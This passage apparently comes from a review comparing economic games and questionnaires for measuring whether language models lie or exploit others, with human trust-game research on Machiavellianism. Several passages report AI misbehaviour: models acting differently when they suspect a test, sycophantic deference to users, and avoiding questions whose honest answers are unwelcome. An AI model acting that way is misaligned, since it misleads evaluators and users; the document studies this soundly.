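- **Dominance:** the reward outweighs players' other motives, such as boredom or the effort of thinking. Smith paid traders a 5-cent commission on each trade partly for this reason.

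Games about manipulation can't fully meet the dominance condition. Smith was studying markets, where concern for the other traders was a nuisance, and he recommended telling each player only about their own rewards. In the sender-receiver game, the sender has to know what the receiver stands to lose, because the experimenter wants to measure reluctance to cause that loss. The payoffs should therefore be large enough that players choose carefully, but not so large that everyone lies, because then the experimenter could not tell Ana from Ben.

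### What real money changes in people

Researchers sometimes run these games without payment to compare hypothetical and real stakes directly. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, randomly assigned 756 online participants to one of four games, with or without a bonus of up to $1 that depended on the result. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 people divide £1 and another 308 divide £5. The dollar figures below come from the first study and the pound figures from the second.

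| Game and stake | Average share offered, hypothetical | Average share offered, paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator game, $1 | 43.8% | 33.2% |
| Ultimatum game, $1 | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| Dictator game, £1 | about 42% | about 42% |
| Dictator game, £5 | 41.1% | 31.4% |

Real money reduced giving by about 10 percentage points in two of the three dictator game comparisons. The small rise in ultimatum game offers was only marginally significant. Amir and colleagues found no significant change in what investors sent, what trustees returned or what players contributed to a public good.

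The trustee result counts against the case for games with payoffs. Keeping an investor's money is the clearest act of exploitation in these four games, yet people returned about as much when generosity was free as when it cost them up to a dollar. Payment could still matter, because a price experiment measures how players react when the experimenter changes the gain from keeping the money. Paid and unpaid players could return the same average amount and still react differently when that gain is doubled.

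Larger stakes have mixed effects. Raihani, Mace and Lamba (2013), in *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*, found that Indian players were less generous with $10, while stake size made very little difference among Americans. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* reviews ultimatum experiments with far bigger sums. Raising the stakes 40-fold in Indonesia did not change offers. In an Indian experiment where the largest stake was slightly more than a year's average income, offers and rejections both fell as the stakes rose, though the experimenters had also told proposers that the lowest possible offer was the rational one. All these experiments measured sharing, trust or cooperation, so they are weak evidence of how payment affects lying.

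Players may also disbelieve the instructions about payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 people, all playing for imaginary money, how likely it was that someone would really be paid. Those who read that payments were "hypothetical" put the chance at 30 percent on average, and fewer than 30 percent of them ruled it out. Of those told plainly that the money was not real, 70 percent ruled out payment. Only 24 people were almost certain of payment. They gave less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

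### A model that nobody pays

Smith remarked that a player who has no right to redeem the experimental good has no more reason to buy it than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares with no claim on Chrysler's earnings. A language model is normally in that position. In the prompt, a false message may earn 6 and a true one 5, but the model cannot collect or spend either amount. Its real reward is the same whatever it does, so the game fails the saliency condition.

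If the payoffs are imaginary, a model gives up nothing by being honest in a game, just as it gives up nothing by being honest on a questionnaire. This is the hardest objection to giving games to models, because it removes the advantage that games were supposed to have. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI Revealed Preferences* about an earlier study that gave models detailed trolley problems and called the answers revealed preferences when the models were still answering a hypothetical question. By that standard, a sender-receiver game in a prompt also records a stated preference, even though its options have numerical payoffs.

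One reply is that models do not need to be paid, because developers train them to pursue goals stated in a prompt. A model told to maximize its earnings has a reason to choose 6 over 5, much as a deployed agent has a reason to seek a lower price when its user asks for one. Smith accepted that telling people to act as if profits were real could be informative, but warned that the results would then depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

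Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested instructions and incentives on seven models. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. The ranking predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then gave each model a writing task, framed as a competition, and told it a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the entries.

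Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one in 51.2 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding an instruction to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models' writing got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they were not simply ignoring the text about the sponsor.

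These results support the claim that models respond to instructions, but they weaken the case for treating a model's choices as evidence of its motives. The models chose consistently between outcomes but did not work harder for the ones they had chosen. The experiment does not show that payoffs in a game have no effect, because the outcomes mostly benefited other people and working harder is different from picking a message. It does suggest that a model could choose the selfish option in game after game without putting any effort into a scheme of its own.

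Stating a goal also changes what a game measures. If a model lies after being told to earn as much as it can, it is partly following instructions. An evaluator can run the game with and without the instruction and report both rates of lying. Including the instruction is closer to how a company would deploy a negotiating agent, but omitting it gives better evidence of what the model does of its own accord.

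### Checking that payoffs matter

Supporters can also test whether a model's choices follow the payoffs without settling whether it wants anything. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) varied the prizes in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' actions match and the other wins if they differ. The prompt described the prizes as dollar earnings. When the larger prizes favored one action and Google's Gemma 4 could reason before answering, it chose that action in all 40 replies to each of 65 prompt versions, out of 72 tested.

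Without reasoning, the models responded less to payoffs. Gemma 4's choices still followed its own prize, but Qwen3.8 and Nemotron showed no statistically reliable response. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will lie for money should therefore check its sensitivity to payoffs under the same reasoning setting.

Language models can respond to the size of the payoffs in a game even when the incentives stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and multiplied all four penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the game for a player who cares only about the penalties, but cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions in different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five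 models cooperated more if the prompt told them they were selfish than if it told them they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more if told they were cooperative.

A player who puts a fixed value on cooperating would have a reason to cooperate less as the payoffs grow, because avoiding a penalty of 10,000 is more tempting than avoiding one of 10. That would explain the fall in cooperation in the Tokyo experiments, but it would not explain a rise. An evaluator could separate real temptation from a reaction to large numbers by writing the same amounts in dollars and in cents. If a model lies for 500 cents but not for 5 dollars, the amount at which it starts lying is a poor measure of how much it values honesty.

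Imaginary money can nevertheless affect models much as real money affects people. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and an even-odds gamble whose average winnings ranged from $10 to $10 million. People tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, and so did four frontier models. At $10, Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of the gamble's average value for certainty, and at $10 million it would give up about 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 to about 8 percent. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, or that alignment training has made them careful when the consequences are large. Under either explanation, a game's results could be useful for prediction even though its payoffs are imaginary.

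### Making the consequences real

An experimenter can go further by building consequences into the task. Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models gambles over tokens and told them that more tokens would mean more GPU cores for the model or for another AI, stronger steering of future responses toward helpful behavior, or $10 per token for a person. All the models except GPT-5.6 responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 comparisons between a gamble with a stated consequence and the same gamble without one, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious.

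However, the models had no evidence of these consequences beyond the prompt, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that the models believed it. Their gambles also involved nobody the model could exploit or deceive. Researchers have also used continued operation as a stake. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which a model tried to earn points but faced a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earned the maximum.

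Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two pieces of work and then do the one they chose, so the choice had a consequence whether or not the models believed it would. In one experiment, the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 80 or 160 temperatures to Celsius. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

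Another of their experiments relates more closely to honesty. When offered a choice of questions, all 20 models tended to avoid those where the honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would pass over such a question about six times in seven if the alternative were otherwise equal. Avoiding a question is not deception, and a sender-receiver game would not detect this avoidance because the sender has to send a message.

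The same design could give the sender a real incentive to lie. If the sender's message is false and the receiver believes it, the sender converts 80 temperatures and the receiver converts 160. If the sender tells the truth, the sender converts 160 and the receiver converts 80. The experimenter would first have to show that the model being tested prefers the shorter list, which is another form of the nonsatiation condition.

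A later round is the easiest consequence to provide, and many repeated games already include one. In the prisoner's dilemma that Han and colleagues used, both players saw the history of the game before each move, so if a model defected in round 1, its opponent could respond to it in round 2. A player's final score correlated strongly with the opponent's cooperation (0.92) and hardly at all with its own (−0.02), so provoking the opponent could lower a model's own score. But, as in a repeated trust game, the prospect of later rounds gives even a purely selfish model a reason to behave well. A one-shot game is therefore better for detecting willingness to exploit, while a repeated game is better for testing whether the model takes future consequences into account.

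### Models that recognize the game

Trust, ultimatum and dictator games appear throughout the economics literature, so a model's training data may include the usual results. Cook and colleagues found signs of this in open models' explanations of their choices. Microsoft's Phi 4 gave away 40 percent, explaining that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That reasoning would make sense in the ultimatum game, but Phi 4 was playing a version of the dictator game in which it would have kept everything if the other player had refused. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing in the same game, and explained this as the rational strategy for a self-interested player.

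Phi 4 may have looked generous and Gemma 3 greedy because both were repeating what they had learned about the game. Cook and colleagues did not separate this knowledge from the models' preferences, and explanations written after a choice may not reveal what caused it. Describing the problem as a currency exchange, which hides the familiar game, shifted allocations toward self-interest. This fits the idea that models are fair partly because they recognize a fairness test, but a currency exchange may also call for different behavior from a gift.

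Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more consistent partly because they treat a gamble as a maths problem and calculate its expected value. Older OpenAI models came closer to the calculated answer when they could see the options side by side or write out their reasoning. In a sender-receiver game, calculating the payoffs usually leads to the false message. A model that treats the game as a maths problem could therefore lie because lying is the correct solution, even if it would not mislead a customer.

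A model can suspect that it is being tested without recognizing the game. Wang and colleagues report that recent models are highly aware of being tested, citing several 2025 studies, including an Apollo Research note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognizes alignment evaluations. The effect on scores is clearest for questionnaires. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more desirable answers when told it was taking a personality test. The evidence for games is less direct, because changing how a game is framed can change the situation itself as well as whether the model suspects a test.

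Wang and colleagues argue that test awareness threatens their results less than most, because the models actually had to do the work they chose and it was not obvious which choice would look good. Neither is true of an ordinary sender-receiver game. The honest message obviously looks good, and a model that suspects a test can send it however large the payoff for lying, because the payoffs are imaginary.

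If a model suspects it is being tested, a game without real stakes is probably about as unreliable as a questionnaire, though the effect on the game is harder to predict. The model might behave well for the evaluator, or it might decide that bluffing is harmless because nobody can really lose. Real stakes would reduce the problem because the model would have to give up some of its payoff to make a good impression, but a model that cared enough about the impression could still do so.

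Some laboratories already report models' choices between tasks alongside other test results. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 describe the models' revealed preferences along five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These tests do not measure whether Claude would exploit or deceive someone for its own gain.

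## The case for testing one behaviour in its own setting

Suppose a company plans to use a model to buy second-hand cars for its customers and wants to know whether the model will lie to sellers. Some researchers would count the false claims it makes about rival offers while haggling over cars in messages like those it will exchange at work. Any questions they asked it first would be about making false claims to car sellers. Supporters of questionnaires would look at its MACH-IV total, and supporters of games at how often it sends the false message in a sender-receiver game, but these researchers doubt that either score is much use here.

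A broad trait such as agreeableness describes how someone tends to act across many situations, but what they do in one situation also depends on the stakes, the other person and local custom. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human studies in which a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, while a person's stated intention to do that specific thing correlates with it at about 0.47. Squaring these correlations shows that the trait rarely accounts for more than about 4 percent of the variation in behaviour, while the intention accounts for about 22 percent.

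A similar objection applies to economic games. Whether someone lies to a stranger in a game might not predict whether they would lie about a gearbox.

### Broad traits and particular tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether broad traits predict what models do. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning control over one's own conduct in pursuit of a goal. It also did four tasks that the researchers adapted from psychology:

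- **Risk-taking:** decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards pay and bad ones carry a penalty.
- **Implicit bias:** match pleasant and unpleasant words to different social groups.
- **Honesty:** answer factual questions, state a level of confidence, then review each answer and state it again.
- **Sycophancy:** judge a moral dilemma, then judge it again after a user has given the opposite opinion.

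The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the link between each trait and task. Agreeable people conform more, for example, and people with strong self-regulation take fewer risks. About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. But only 52 percent of the significant links were in the direction found in people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

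The largest models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82 percent of the time, GPT-4o 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent. Only the Qwen result was reliably above chance.

The study's design makes this failure less surprising. Each model answered 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, and the analysis looked for links among those runs. Kocielnik and colleagues, who are largely the same team, later checked whether Big Five scores from such runs are repeatable. When they gave a model the same settings in a new conversation, its two scores for a trait correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, so the differences between runs were too random to predict much.

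The persona experiment avoids this problem because the scores changed a lot. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores under all three ways of writing the persona, but had only a small and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation raised self-regulation scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

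Kocielnik and colleagues then asked whether narrower questions would do better. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to doing it, the pressure they feel from others, and how much control they think they have over it. The intention then leads to the behaviour. Questions written for the theory specify the action, its target, the context and the time. A Big Five item might ask whether you are a cautious person, whereas a Planned Behavior item asks whether you intend to play cautiously in this card game over the next 20 rounds.

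The experiment tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, on versions of the same four tasks.

1. The researchers chose two policies for each task. For sycophancy, these were relying on independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain.
2. The model rated 13 statements about one of the policies from 1 to 7, for instance that it intended to follow the policy or that doing so would be sensible.
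3. The model did the task, either in the same conversation, where it could see its ratings, or in a new one. Nothing in the prompt told it to act consistently with its ratings.
4. The researchers scored how closely its behaviour matched the policy. They repeated this for both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 pairs of scores per model and task.
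5. They calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged across models.

For comparison, the same models also completed the Big Five Inventory before the same tasks. The table shows the results for the planned-behaviour scale that did best on each task (attitude for honesty, intention for the others) and for the best Big Five trait.

| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations | Big Five, same conversation |
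| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Within one conversation, the specific items correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 on average, excluding the implicit bias task. The researchers had expected a different result on that task because it concerns associations that people don't deliberately control. Models tended to endorse unbiased sorting and then sort the words stereotypically. The Big Five traits didn't predict behaviour on any task. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task in a single model, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

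The model average of 0.40 is close to the human figure of 0.47, but the human figure compares people with each other, while the model figure largely compares one model's responses to two versions of a questionnaire. Suppose a model always rates independence 6 and deference 3. After the statements about independence, it never gives in to the user, so its behaviour matches the policy 100 percent of the time. After the statements about deference, it gives in on 43 percent of dilemmas, a match of 43 percent. All 54 pairs of scores then fall on two points and the correlation is 1, even though the model may only be reacting to the statements it has just read.

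The ratings in this example are invented, but 0 and 43 percent are close to the average rates at which the models gave in. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that on every task except risk-taking, the scores form two clusters, one for each policy. They also tested whether models that rated the two policies further apart also differed more in their behaviour under them. The correlation was 0.46 for risk-taking but −0.02 for sycophancy. The risk-taking card game therefore provides the best evidence that specific questions measure something about behaviour, although its correlation in the main analysis was the weakest of the three.

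### When the model can't see its answers

A deployed model won't usually have a questionnaire about its intentions in the conversation, so the results from separate conversations matter more. Sycophancy is the clearest failure. The models rated the policies fairly similarly in both conditions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one condition did not correlate with their behaviour in the other (−0.02). They gave in to the user on 55 percent of dilemmas with no questionnaire in the conversation, and on 17 percent after a Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention deferring to anyone.

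An evaluator who asked about independence and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would therefore have seen almost no sycophancy, even though the models normally gave in more than half the time. Asking about a behaviour can change it, and a question that names the behaviour more precisely may give a stronger hint. The earlier experiments on questionnaires suggest that naming the behaviour also makes faking easier.

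The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53, but the average depends on three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

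The researchers also tried giving the models a stable identity with 30 character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who plays video games. The characters made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between a model's openness scores in two conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the link between self-report and behaviour did not return in any of the nine models where it had disappeared, and the average correlation for honesty fell further, to 0.38.

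These experiments treat "honesty" as calibrated confidence, measuring whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and how that confidence changes on review. They don't directly test strategic manipulation. A model could report its confidence perfectly and still lie to a car seller to get a lower price. None of the tasks is a bargaining or trust game, and the model never gains at someone else's expense. To apply the method to manipulation, a researcher could ask a model whether it intends to tell the receiver which option pays the receiver more, even if the model would earn less, and then run the sender-receiver game in a new conversation.

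### Turning questionnaire items into situations

TRAIT, the scenario questionnaire by Lee and colleagues, is a situational judgment test with fixed answer options. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, made a version in which the model answers freely, as it would when advising a user.

They started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and dropped those that could not be turned into advice, such as one about sweating when anxious. They reworded the remaining 161 as recommendations. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became advice to do so. A language model then wrote 16 situations for each statement. In one, the user's sister has missed the deadline to repay $500. The user needs the money for a date, but she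 has just lost her job. Giving her more time supports the statement, and asking for the money now opposes it.

Three people checked each situation, and 2,357 situations passed. Ten other people then chose the action they preferred. The researchers collected 20 replies per situation from each of 25 models and had Gemini 3 Flash classify which action each reply recommended.

Because each situation came from a particular statement, they could also ask the models to rate those statements and compare the ratings with the advice. They used only situations where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing the socially accepted answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in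 their advice.

The mismatch in ranking is the stronger finding, because a rating of 4 out of 7 need not correspond to choosing an action half the time, and people were divided over these situations. The mismatch also counts against the view that closely related questions are enough. A statement about thinking before acting describes a kind of behaviour without specifying the situation. In one case, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten people would have waited. A model could sincerely endorse thinking before acting and still give that advice.

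Supporters of questionnaires can adopt situational judgment tests and still cover the range of topics that broad scales do. For example, the MACH-IV item about giving one's real reasons when asking for a favour could become a situation in which the model needs a supplier to extend a deadline and can either admit a mistake or invent an excuse. The models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested advised other people and gained nothing from the advice, so the study did not cover this kind of situation.

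### The questionnaire side's reply

Supporters of questionnaires can also argue that some of these failures come from forcing a model to state preferences it doesn't have. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer that the two values were equal or that it depended, they did so in at least 48 percent of the value comparisons. Excluding those answers brought the two rankings closer together, raising their correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

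This supports letting models decline to answer, but it doesn't justify relying on broad scores. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed the same neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained. A deployed model may also be free to avoid a definite choice.

Another reply is that Kocielnik and colleagues mostly measured variation within one model, which doesn't much help a company choosing between models. In comparisons between models, the specific items lose most of their advantage. Models with higher average neuroticism scores took fewer risks, with a standardized coefficient of 0.63, compared with 0.24 for stated intentions about the card game. But there were only 11 models, and openness was linked to implicit bias in the opposite direction from that found in people. These results support testing broad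 traits on more models, but are too weak to justify relying on them now.

### One game in forty wordings

Dong and colleagues tested games for the same weakness, using 40 payoff-equivalent wordings for each of seven games. In one version of the trust game, the player can send money to a business partner for a joint marketing campaign, while in another the money is for opening a new branch. The amounts available, the multiplier and the partner's freedom to return nothing are the same in both.

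The researchers gave the games to GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters), and varied the stakes. They fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choice from the stakes, using its choices under some of the wordings, and fitted a second formula using choices under a new wording. They then used both formulas to predict further choices under the new wording. If the wording made no difference, the two formulas would give almost the same predictions.

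The researchers measured the disagreement with total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model offers 5 in all ten test cases under the new wording. The formula fitted to that wording predicts an offer of about 5 every time, while the formula from the old wordings predicts about 5 in seven cases and about 4 in three. The two formulas differ by 0.30 in the share of offers they predict near 5, and by 0.30 in the share near 4. Adding these differences and halving the sum gives a total variation distance of 0.30. The two formulas therefore can't differ by more than 0.30 on any measure of these results that runs from 0 to 1.

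| Game | Average distance | Change with written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 0.525 | −0.044 |
| Dictator | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Public goods | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Two players, two actions each | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Guess a fraction of the group's average | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Choice between two lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |

The games about sharing, trust and cooperation had the largest distances, and the choice between lotteries had the smallest. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering reduced the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326, but it worsened the results in the ultimatum game. In the trust game, it improved the larger Llama model's results and worsened the smaller one's. Reasoning can direct a model to the payoffs, or give it more opportunity to argue about fairness from details of the story.

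A model trained to reason might be more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.049 on lotteries, 0.129 on the guessing game and 0.049 on the game in which each player has two actions, close to or better than the best of the other models. But Dong and colleagues didn't test it on trust, ultimatum, public goods or dictator games, so its consistency in the games most relevant to manipulation is unknown.

Even for the four main models, the study leaves out the most revealing choices. It recorded how much the investor sent in the trust game, but not whether the trustee kept the money. In the ultimatum game it recorded only the offer, and it included no sender-receiver game. The results show that wording can affect choices in social games, but not how much it would change exploitation or lying.

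### The games side's reply

Supporters of games can point out that total variation distance doesn't measure the size of a disagreement. If the actual offer is 5, predicting 4 can count as much as predicting 0. The problem looks much smaller by ordinary prediction error, which Dong and colleagues also report. Using the formula from other wordings increased the typical error by about 3 percent in the trust game and just under 4 percent in the ultimatum game.

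The method may also explain part of the gap between lotteries and social games. The distance compares predictions paired with actual choices. A lottery has only two possible choices, so disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. An ultimatum game with a stake of up to $200,000 has a huge number of possible offers, so disagreements are less likely to cancel. Lotteries also had the smallest increase in ordinary error, so they probably are more stable, but the tenfold difference in distance exaggerates how much more.

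Some rewordings also change the situation, and describing a game as a currency exchange may be one of them. In the dictator game, a fair-minded person might give away more of the same sum if it were left over from a research project than if it were a performance bonus.

The practical reply is again to average over many wordings and report the spread. Suppose a model's rate of lying varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging over 40 randomly chosen wordings would give a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to compare models. But the average would not precisely predict the car-buying agent's rate, which could still easily be 20 points higher or lower. The prompts that Dong and colleagues used may also vary less than real conversations do, because most were ChatGPT rewrites of one template.

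### The cost of a separate test for every setting

Testing in the real setting deals with that last problem, but each test is narrow. A test of lying about rival offers for cars doesn't cover lying about a customer's budget, or negotiating a lease. If behaviour carries over as poorly as the third view holds, each new use needs its own test, and a company can't test uses it hasn't thought of. Evaluators have to decide which differences between settings matter, and they could easily get this wrong. In the sycophancy results, an unrelated questionnaire earlier in the conversation changed the behaviour. Even a test that closely matches the real setting may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

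There may also be little reason to ask a model about its intentions when observing its behaviour can cost so little. Kocielnik and colleagues spent around $200 on about 103,000 model calls, covering both the questionnaires and the tasks. Self-reports would save more where the behaviour is expensive or dangerous to stage, such as a negotiation lasting months or an agent with access to real bank accounts. But in those cases evaluators would have the least behaviour to check the answers against.

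## Do questionnaires predict exploitation in people?

Questionnaires predict exploitation in people, but only weakly. People who score high on Machiavellianism tend to keep more of the money that others entrust to them, share less with strangers and cooperate less in groups. The correlations are around 0.2 at best, and they shrink or disappear in games where the other player can refuse a deal. When the other player can punish, some high scorers cooperate because it earns them more money.

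### Trusting and repaying trust

The two best-known trust game studies seem to contradict each other. In *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002) found that MACH-IV scores did not predict whether people trusted a partner, but that high scorers were less likely to repay trust. In *Playing both roles in the trust game*, Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003) found that high scorers sent less money as investors but were no less trustworthy as trustees.

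A questionnaire about manipulation should predict what trustees do, because they can exploit investors by keeping the money. The prediction for investors is less clear. High scorers tend to be cynical and expect to be cheated, so they have reason to send little, but they also tend to like risk, which could lead them to send more.

Burks and colleagues had 130 students at Middlebury College in Vermont play the trust game with $10 in cash. Students sent 8 cents less for each extra point they scored on MACH-IV, or 6 cents less after accounting for sex and ethnicity. The scores had a standard deviation of about 17, so a student who scored one standard deviation above another sent roughly $1.00 to $1.40 less on average. The amount sent differed more, by about $1.70, depending on which of two experimenters read out the instructions.

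Two features of this design could explain why the score did not predict what trustees returned, and why it did predict what investors sent:

- **Playing both roles.** 86 of the 130 students played as investor and as trustee, with different partners, and this made them much less generous. Trustees who played only one role returned 40 percent of what they received. Those who knew from the start that they would play both returned 14 percent, and nearly all of them kept everything. If low scorers keep the money too, no questionnaire can pick out the exploiters.
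- **Answering afterwards.** The students completed MACH-IV after making their decisions. Someone who has just refused to trust a stranger may find it comfortable to agree that people are vicious. Burks and colleagues raise this worry about another of their questions, and it applies to MACH-IV as well.

They also caution that Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues used a modified game and different procedures, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

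In *Machiavellian Individuals’ Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game*, Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei (2018) had 116 Hungarian students complete MACH-IV before playing a trust game. Each student played as investor and then as trustee for about $4, and the computer doubled the investment. MACH-IV scores had no relationship with the amount sent (a correlation of −0.005), but higher scorers returned less (−0.205), which agrees with Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues. High scorers returned 427 forints on average and low scorers 514, a difference of only about 35 cents. With 116 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.37 to −0.02.

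High scorers also finished with more money (a correlation of 0.218). Their partner was really the experimenter, who controlled how much they got back, so this does not show that they were good at manipulating anyone.

More data mostly resolves the disagreement. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of personality in six kinds of game. Machiavellianism correlated at −0.16 with the amount investors sent (10 samples) and at −0.20 with the amount trustees returned (11 samples). The two original positive findings were therefore probably right, and the two null results were probably misleading. A study of 100 people would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about half the time.

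Guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong even in private, is a more specific predictor of how trustees behave. In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) found across six studies that it predicted trustworthiness better than any Big Five trait did. Guilt-prone people behaved better when someone was relying on them, but they were not more generous in general. Levine and colleagues argue that Machiavellianism is a different kind of trait because high scorers want to gain and have no particular wish to let anyone down. They may repay trust whenever doing so is profitable.

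### When the other player can punish

In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains while they decided how to divide money with someone else. The recipient could punish an unfair division in one condition but not in the other. The participants also completed a Machiavellianism questionnaire. According to Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment*, the highest scorers offered little or nothing when they could not be punished, and just enough to avoid retaliation when they could. Ernst Fehr, an economist who worked on the study, called them "socially intelligent, selfish people".

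Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark Side of Personality*, tested the same idea on 179 students in Zurich, using a trust game with larger stakes. Both players started with 20 Swiss francs (about $21). The investor could send 10 francs or nothing, and the experimenters tripled the 10, which left the trustee with 50. In one version, the game ended after the trustee decided how much to return. In the other, the investor could then pay to take money away from the trustee as punishment, at a rate of five francs for each franc spent.

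The threat of punishment can make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose a trustee has 50 francs and expects an investor who gets nothing back to spend 7 francs on punishment, which would take 35 from the trustee. Keeping everything would leave the trustee with 15 francs, whereas returning 20 would leave 30 if that satisfied the investor. A trustee who cares only about money therefore returns 20 when punishment is possible and nothing when it isn't. A fair trustee returns about the same in both versions.

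Engelmann and colleagues had given the students a large set of questionnaires some days before. They combined the answers into five factors, including one called anti-sociality. People high on this factor had high MACH-IV scores and low scores for empathy, agreeableness and trustworthiness. Without punishment, antisocial trustees returned less than others. When investors could punish, trustees returned more on average (14.81 francs instead of 11.30), and antisocial trustees increased their returns the most.

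Investors showed a similar pattern. The option to punish raised the share who sent money from 60.7 to 74.3 percent. The rise was larger among antisocial investors, whose expectations of how much they would get back also rose more. With these strategies, more antisocial participants had higher potential earnings, by 2.10 francs without punishment and 1.25 francs with it for each unit on the anti-sociality factor (roughly one standard deviation).

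Antisocial investors also punished trustees at their own expense, which calculated selfishness does not explain. When a trustee returned nothing, investors spent about 2 francs more on punishment for each additional unit they scored on the factor. The game was anonymous, players changed partners every round, and nobody learned the results until the end, so punishing could not teach a trustee to behave better. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial trustees expect harsh punishment because they would inflict it themselves. The factor also mixes MACH-IV with many other scales, so we can't tell from these results how much Machiavellianism contributes on its own.

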